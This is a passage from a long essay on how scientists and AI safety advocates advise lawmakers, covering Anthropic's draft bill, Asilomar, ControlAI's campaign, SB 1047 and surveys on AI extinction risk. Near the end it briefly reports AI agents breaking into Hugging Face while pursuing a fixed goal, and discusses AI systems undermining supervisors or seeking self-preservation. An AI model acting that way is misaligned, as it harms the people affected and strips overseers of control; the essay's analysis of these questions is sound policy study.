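TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies". But Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive and that much of the criticism came from people who usually agree with it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock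 of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that evaluators would not need a licence, and expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Suppose evaluators found that a model could guide a terrorist through making a virus, but nobody knew of one who was trying. A judge might well decide that the danger was serious but not "imminent", and the developer could release the model.

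Anthropic soon told lawmakers that it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". On 7 December Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's ideas as legal text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), reports that he accepted final responsibility for the mistakes. He contrasted the draft with his work on California's SB 1047, for which he had sketched several alternative structures himself, written most of a letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. Many readers were angrier about his personal role in SB 1047, and asked why the head of a private company was designing laws at all.

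His explanation makes it less likely that the draft revealed a hidden wish for weak rules. It is still awkward that a company calling the matter urgent gave Congress legal text its chief executive had not read. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to set stricter rules. Officials can hold him to this by comparing the essay with whatever text Anthropic's lobbyists support next.

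### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s could answer an objection like Scott's more easily because they had stopped the work they were warning about. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes, and Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a simple way to join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria, and many laboratories could copy the method.

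In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in Science. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would insert DNA from tumour or other animal viruses. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any harm. The signatories gave up this work themselves, and no one is known to have broken the pause.

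About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that experiments they judged riskier would need stricter physical and biological containment, and that researchers should not do the most dangerous ones for the time being. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory worker fell ill, which made several doubters more willing to accept rules.

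In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Work on DNA from monkeys and apes required much stricter conditions than work on DNA from harmless bacteria, because primate DNA was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions that took the agency's money, so companies could ignore them.

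The Cambridge hearings led the city council to halt the riskier experiments while a local board studied them. The board's members, who included a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, had no stake in the research and no training in molecular biology, but they reached a decision that the universities could accept. In January 1977 they recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance the next month.

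Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to industry. Many biologists, including some who had supported the pause, lobbied against the bills, and none passed. New evidence helped their case. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain could not become an epidemic germ. In 1979 Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin reported tests showing that the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, was far less infectious inside bacteria than as an ordinary virus. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines that January, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions.

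The biologists paused work before anyone forced them to, and they changed the rules when results came in. AI companies would find both harder to copy. The pause delayed a small number of academic laboratories by several months, and most of them depended on one public funder. Some of the 1974 signatories also had commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which used the method to make human insulin.

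### What the Asilomar meeting left out

The organisers limited the Asilomar meeting to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, partly because they doubted the group could otherwise agree on anything in four days. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was in those years building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

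The public was absent too, apart from some journalists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. He said they were making public policy and "making it in private".

Some historians therefore reject Asilomar as a model. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argued that biologists kept control of the subject and held off stronger regulation by treating it as a technical question about accidents. J. Benjamin Hurlbut's *Remembering the Future* (2015) criticizes the usual story of Asilomar for teaching that scientists should decide which dangers deserve attention and that the public should wait to hear from them. Defenders reply that the narrow agenda produced an agreement and that no epidemic followed. But the experiments turned out to be much safer than critics had feared, so nobody can say how much the rules did to prevent one.

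The people who draft the rules for AI have the same power to set the agenda. Anthropic's October bill named only three kinds of catastrophe for which the government could block a model. Berg doubted that other fields could repeat Asilomar. He wrote in Nature in 2008 that publicly funded scientists have to work out rules with the public early, because it is too late once companies dominate the research.

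### Bird flu and the return of outside control

Virologists tried a pause of their own in 2012, with a much worse result. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to leave out details of the work that might help a terrorist.

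The next month 39 flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause on such work, which they later extended to about a year. Unlike Berg, they stopped after the most controversial experiments were finished. In their statement they defended the research and said they would use the time to explain its benefits. The advisory board reversed its advice on the papers in March 2012, and both appeared in full within months. Critics could reasonably see the pause as a way to let the anger die down.

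Accidents then weakened the claim that laboratories could manage their own safety. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, said dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at a government laboratory near Washington. That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily.

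The funding pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a system for a panel to review such experiments before the government funded them. The government kept the panel's members and reasons secret. The public learned from a 2019 report in Science that the panel had approved more work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The panel had reviewed only a few projects by the time Covid-19 arrived, so virologists could not point to a strict and open system when people began asking what laboratories had been doing.

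In May 2025, President Trump took the decision away from scientists by halting funding until the government had a new policy. His order called for independent, top-down oversight, audits and public reporting. Researchers who broke the rules could lose eligibility for federal grants for up to five years. That summer, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies.

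## Choosing between giving advice and campaigning

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 used the time to defend it, so officials who consulted them were hearing from people who were both experts and advocates. AI safety experts often have both roles too. One of them may brief a committee on tests of a new model, then sign a letter the next day asking the same committee to ban the model's successors. The committee then has to decide whether the briefing was part of the campaign for a ban.

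### What each choice costs

An expert who only lays out options, as Pielke's honest broker does, can work with governments of any party, and legislators who disagree about AI can all use the same briefing. But nobody in the room then argues for the option the expert privately thinks is the only safe one. A ministry may pick the cheapest option and say, accurately, that the experts had included it. If the evidence frightens the expert, a neutral briefing also leaves that out, though officials would want to know it.

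Legislators need advocates as well as advisers, because somebody has to suggest wording for a bill, count likely votes and answer the lobbyists on the other side. But once experts have committed themselves to a bill, officials have reason to discount any new evidence from them that supports it.

Many groups both advise and campaign, but do so under separate names. American tax law encourages this, since a charity may spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying, while a sister organisation whose donors get no tax deduction may lobby freely. The Center for AI Safety lobbies through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Separate names help officials see whether a speaker is advising or campaigning, but the two organisations usually share leaders and donors. Individuals can also keep their roles separate. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,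 reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, said he thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course, and added that he was not speaking for his employer.

### The dispute over plain warnings

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), Gabriel Alfour accused most of the field of avoiding the subject it cares about most. Alfour devised the strategy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence by briefing politicians about extinction and asking each to take a public position. He wrote that think tanks almost never mention extinction plainly to policymakers because they worry about looking respectable and about the "Overton window", the range of ideas a politician can support without seeming extreme. Experts had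 warned ControlAI that politicians were not ready to hear about extinction or binding regulation, and some had recommended sticking to current issues.

Alfour divides the work into getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care and getting them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because politicians already want to stay alive. He says most politicians his colleagues meet have never heard of the danger. If he is right, an organisation that softens its warning to avoid losing an argument has misjudged the problem, since politicians have barely started to debate the danger.

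In the discussion under the essay, he added that it is dishonest for people who believe in extinction risk to work on AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear. Officials have reason to agree, at least in part. A legislator who took advice on incident reporting, and learned a year later that the adviser had expected AI to kill everyone, would wonder what else the adviser had left out. But a specialist in computer chips doesn't have to raise extinction risk at the start of every meeting. It seems enough for advisers to answer honestly when asked, and never to give one reason for a policy while holding another. An official can test the stated reason by asking whether the adviser would still support the policy if their greatest fear turned out to be mistaken.

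The main argument for restraint is that it preserves access to policymakers. Committee staff go back to experts who answer their questions, and may stop calling someone who turns every question into a warning about extinction. Modest measures can also pass sooner and produce evidence for stronger ones. One reader told Alfour that nobody yet knew whether demanding an immediate moratorium worked better than seeking more money for the AI Security Institute and better tests. Blunt campaigners also depend on cautious testers for their best examples. The same reader found a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, and much of it was about experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations that Alfour considers a distraction.

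Others would start with a message other than extinction risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, far more than have ever thought about superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the field for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action, and suggests that a recent attack may have been a foreseeable result. However, people who join a coalition because of another worry, such as children's use of chatbots, may leave once there is a law about it.

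### ControlAI's results with legislators

ControlAI had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it started writing to them in December 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that about 80–85% of the politicians ControlAI had met by mid-May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. This supports Alfour's claim that most officials had not heard the warning about AI, at least in Britain and before the incidents of 2026.

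García Martínez began by showing politicians the 2023 statement on extinction and having them read down the list of signatories, because an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to say convincingly that AI could cause extinction. If they objected that company bosses were hyping their products, García Martínez mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the dangers, and employees who had risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. The method relies on the credibility of people who mostly do not campaign full time, and it will stop working if politicians come to see them as campaigners too. Alfour admits that the statement is getting old and that its signatories have since been less explicit.

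About a third of the politicians in those early meetings signed ControlAI's own statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, and that roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The analysis calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, and discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

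The ranking depends on which legislators it includes. Of the 125 legislators, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the other 93 sat in the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 46 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons. The table uses the analysis's figures but counts only MPs.

| Campaign | Time taken | MPs who signed | MPs per year | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
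| ControlAI | 16 months | About 46 | About 35 | Statement on AI risk and regulation |
| Zero Hour | About 5.5 years | 192 | About 35 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | About 12 months | 87 | 87 | Support for a referendum on the European Union |
| The Big Ask | 3.5 years | 412 | About 118 | Parliamentary motion for a climate law |

On this count ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It still did well, given that it had about three people working on Parliament and few MPs knew the subject. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over a hundred staff, but the Big Ask also ended with an act of Parliament.

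The statement is milder than the briefings. It reports that scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. An MP could agree with all of that and still think extinction very unlikely. Alfour's critic searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found that only Lake had discussed superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about matters such as deepfakes. Supporters also have other aims. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include large investment in British AI.

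ControlAI says its campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a debate on 8 January in which one peer called for an international ban on superintelligence and recalled speaking about the subject in the House as a hereditary peer in their twenties. ControlAI may have helped peers like this one to get a debate, but it did not have to convince all of them.

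On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that asked much more of politicians. ControlAI wrote it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* openly states. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create criminal offences to enforce a ban, restrict the precursors of superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The experts who had told ControlAI that politicians would never take up such proposals were wrong.

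The government still rejected the bill, and bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. Defenders of restraint could say that ControlAI has persuaded people who don't make the decisions. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. But quieter groups were not doing much better. At the department responsible for AI, everyone from outside industry had 28 meetings in total, while Google and DeepMind had 37.

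The campaign has spread to other countries. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and attributes a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament to this work. Nobody has directly compared plain briefings with cautious ones. A donor could pay for both kinds, assign MPs to them at random and check a year later which of them had asked a question in Parliament or voted for a bill.

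### The Center for AI Policy's appeal for money

The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, lobbied the US Congress directly. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required permits for the most powerful AI systems and given officials emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the usual donors had not provided enough money to continue. He wrote that the organisation would have to close unless it received more within thirty days, and that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make later advocates' work harder.

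Green-Lowe thought the field paid for too much research and too little advocacy. Alfour similarly says donors kept asking why ControlAI did not take on less troublesome projects. Both men wanted donations, so their accounts may be biased, and a donor may have thought the Center's bill unwise or its lobbying ineffective. Still, the accounts are evidence against critics who think rich donors will pay for any alarm about AI. They also suggest that when an adviser who depends on a few large donors gives officials a cautious briefing, the adviser may be protecting the grant rather than the relationship with the committee.

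### SB 1047

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund became one of three sponsors of California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. In California a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps to write and promote it. The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action.

The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to:

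- write a safety plan and follow it;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- protect employees who reported dangers.

They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

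Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Wiener removed a planned state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

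Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models. Smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters suspected that he had given in to the industry. The veto message can't settle that, but in it he criticised the bill's design and did not accuse its sponsors of bad faith.

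Newsom then asked for advice from a group led by Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes. Their June 2025 report set out principles without endorsing any bill, and favoured openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener worked the recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law probably needed both the campaigners, who had made the subject hard to ignore, and a panel closer to Pielke's honest broker, which gave the governor an approach he could accept.

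The sponsors' standing suffered less than one might expect. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned to sponsor SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not return. Its opponents had emphasized Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, but there is no public evidence that Wiener kept the group out. Sponsorship also brought legal trouble for Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 during its lawsuit with Musk. The subpoena asked for Encode's messages about SB 53, among other things.

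### The atomic scientists in Washington

In June 1945 seven scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a secret report. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to foreign observers, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it on Japan. They argued that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, and that a surprise attack would ruin the chance of an agreement to prevent an arms race.

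The Franck Report's argument was part physics and part a guess about diplomacy. Officials asked four other physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whether a demonstration of the bomb could end the war, and they replied that none was likely to. They also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, although they had just given advice on one. Franck's group had no way to appeal to the public, and its advice was rejected. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

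After the war the scientists could campaign openly. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere formed a federation, now the Federation of American Scientists, and opened a small office in Washington. They explained the physics to legislators and journalists and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

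The scientists won only part of what they wanted, even though the bomb plainly worked and they had no company that stood to profit. The act kept strict secrecy, and they did not achieve their larger goal of international control.

Critics kept asking atomic scientists to confine their official opinions to established scientific facts, but many of the scientists also claimed authority over atomic politics. Some were attacked because of their prominence. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, one of the weakest links in the country's atomic security, but it never proved him disloyal.

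Working quietly inside government was no safer than campaigning. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided to build it anyway. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Oppenheimer's career as an adviser ended in 1954 after he had recommended against the hydrogen bomb.

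The security board that heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case called him loyal but criticised his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission then voted four to one to deny him clearance, citing his character and his communist friends. His enemies had several motives, and he had lied to security officers, as he later admitted. But he had given his disputed advice about the bomb in secret, through the proper channel, at the government's request. In 2022 the Energy Department voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

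### The test-ban debate

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests, and press coverage of his work added to public anger. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete test ban, and 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks.

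Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, took the other side and debated Pauling on television in February 1958. Much of their quarrel about fallout came from different ways of describing a small risk. Suppose fallout gave each person a one in 100,000 chance of dying from it. Teller would compare that with ordinary dangers, such as being slightly overweight, and call it negligible. Pauling would multiply it by a world population of almost three billion and get nearly 30,000 deaths. Scientists also disagreed about whether such low doses did any harm, and nobody could then measure the effect.

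Congress heard a second argument, over whether inspectors could catch a country that tested bombs underground. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva that a worldwide network of about 170 land stations could detect most explosions above five kilotons. Data from new American tests soon made this look optimistic. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a very large underground cavity would shake the ground far less. Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, checked the theory, found it sound and presented it to the Soviet scientists himself, although it weakened his case. Teller thought the chance of cheating was a reason to reject a ban. Bethe doubted that anyone would dig such holes in secret, and thought a little cheating was less dangerous than an endless arms race.

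In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. At the Senate hearings that August, Teller warned that it would endanger the country. John Foster, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, also opposed it, while Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it. Paul Rubinson argues in *"Crucified on a Cross of Atoms"*, a 2011 article in the journal Diplomatic History, that such disagreements weakened the scientists' image as objective experts.

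The Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19. Physicists could not have settled the matter alone, because senators were also weighing the support of the military chiefs and President Kennedy's promise to continue testing underground. Some of the scientists' lost reputation for impartiality was perhaps not worth keeping, since it had let them present opinions about the Soviet Union as physics. But scientists who had only reported measurements lost standing along with campaigners such as Teller and Pauling. AI researchers who publish test results run the same risk when better-known colleagues campaign on either side.

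### Experiments on scientists who take sides

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate. They showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. The mildest only gave information, and others urged action or supported a specific policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five versions, including one in which he supported a specific policy, limiting carbon dioxide from power stations. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

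So being specific can't be the whole explanation. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or may not have expected a climate scientist to recommend it, and the experiment did not test which. Readers' trust in climate scientists in general was about the same in all six versions. An AI researcher might likewise lose no credibility by supporting audits but a good deal by supporting a ban, though this has not been established.

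Supporting a candidate looks riskier. The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021, published in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang showed some participants the endorsement and the rest an unrelated message about the journal. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted Nature much less and asked for fewer of its articles about Covid-19. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their view of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates. A testing organisation whose donors or leaders finance election campaigns could lose the trust of some legislators in the same way.

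Both experiments studied members of the public who read one short message from a stranger. Legislators meet lobbyists every week and expect people to want something from them, so open advocacy may shock them less. They can also compare what an expert told them last year with what happened. But they may have to vote on the policy, and opponents will tell them about an expert's past campaigns. Experience also may not protect politicians from the public's biases. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave several hundred politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel standard tests of decision-making, and found them at least as prone to common errors as ordinary citizens.

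Experts can't rely on legislators to tell them when they have gone too far. García Martínez found parliamentarians too polite to call a briefing stupid or a waste of time, and learned to judge a meeting by whether they signed, introduced a colleague or offered to host an event.

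## Reporting what experts agree and disagree on

In 1963, the directors of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories gave the Senate opposite advice on the test ban. Officials now hear equally eminent experts contradict each other about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for work that made today's AI possible. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results, while LeCun thinks the chance of this is close to zero.

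In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. A layperson can compare how well each expert answers the other's arguments, find out what other specialists think of them, look for interests and biases, and check their past record. A layperson can also count the experts on each side, which is the easiest method but the most likely to mislead.

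### Why signatures don't settle it

A petition shows who signed, but not how many people declined or never heard of it. The organizers of a US petition launched in 1998 against limits on greenhouse gases eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures. Anyone with a degree in a scientific subject could sign, and few of the signatories studied the climate. Over ten million Americans had such a degree, so roughly 0.3% of those eligible had signed.

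The 2023 statement on extinction had a much more expert list of signatories, but it was one sentence long. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both honestly sign it.

Signatories may also have learned their opinions from each other. Suppose every expert's estimate of a risk contains some error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the estimates of *N* experts is then only as good as averaging

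*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred experts are worth about nine independent experts, and a thousand are worth about ten. Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers, but an official who has already heard from a hundred of them would probably learn more from one good specialist in another discipline than from nine hundred more signatures.

### What AI researchers disagree about

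The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) traces the dispute over loss of control to disagreements about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. For people to lose control in a severe and lasting way, an AI system would need the ability to undermine its supervisors, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm.

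A researcher can call the outcome implausible by rejecting any one of these claims. One sceptic may think that AI will never carry out long plans reliably, and another may expect monitoring to catch a misbehaving system in time. A system that worked unsupervised for a month would be evidence against the first sceptic but not the second. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a sceptical case by going through an older chain of reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. An official can ask any expert which claim they doubt and what evidence would change their mind.

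Other critics object to discussing a future AI catastrophe at all. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 editorial in Nature, which asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Those risks include biased decisions about jobs or loans, false information and deepfake pornography. These critics often dispute the forecasts too, but they mainly disagree about priorities and who is to blame, so more tests of AI models would not persuade them.

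A scientific panel set up by the United Nations treated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence about loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the agents had done what OpenAI built them to do, because the company had given them a fixed goal, taken away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. In their view, describing the result as misbehaviour by a machine takes attention away from the company. They also objected to the panel's statement that agents "willingly" took a risk for their group, because it treats text generated by a model as proof of a motive.

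Tucker and colleagues would rather hold companies liable, which doesn't require agreement about extinction. This appeals to an official who must act while experts disagree, since LeCun and Hinton could both accept that OpenAI should pay for a break-in. But liability is less useful against the disaster Hinton fears, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there would be no courts after an extinction. The panel had noted that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover.

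### Surveys of researchers

A survey improves on a petition because its organisers know how many people they asked. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Groups of respondents received different versions of the question about extinction.

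| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was twice as high. Wording mattered even more for dates. The same researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Although these researchers build AI, their answers suggest that most of them don't have a settled forecast.

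The 15% response rate is a further problem. About 40% of those who answered gave extinction at least a one-in-ten chance. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did. The true figure is presumably much closer to 40%. The organisers tried to avoid hearing only from worried researchers by paying participants and revealing little about the subject beforehand.

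In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what causes the differences. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Most respondents were academics, and about a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the study.

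Respondents' ratings of nine statements fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

In the survey's headline result, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. A campaigner and a lobbyist could both quote the survey accurately while citing only the figure that supports their case.

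Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term well were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, with people who are already worried reading more about the danger.

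One part of the study could separate these explanations. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. A few pages cannot teach someone AI safety thoroughly, but the result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

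The full study gives officials two more reasons to treat it with care. According to its summary, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. The published averages for safety researchers are also all consistent with just seven people having answered.

### Do extinction warnings distract from other harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In three online experiments in 2024, some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British.

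The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause present harms. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. That result was borderline statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. The drop did not reappear when they repeated the test on 4,800 new people.

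So the public can worry about both, at least during a short online survey. Critics such as Tucker are more concerned about officials, who have to choose what goes on an agenda. A committee with time for two hearings on AI can't hold one on extinction without giving up a hearing on something else, even if its members care about both. To test whether warnings like Coxon's displace other issues, someone would have to count hearings, grants and staff before and after the warnings.

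### How the IPCC produces an assessment

Climate researchers have had to deal with public disagreement for much longer. In 1988 governments set up the IPCC to tell them what the published research showed and how certain it was. The IPCC does no research of its own. Each of its large assessments goes through the same steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline of the report.
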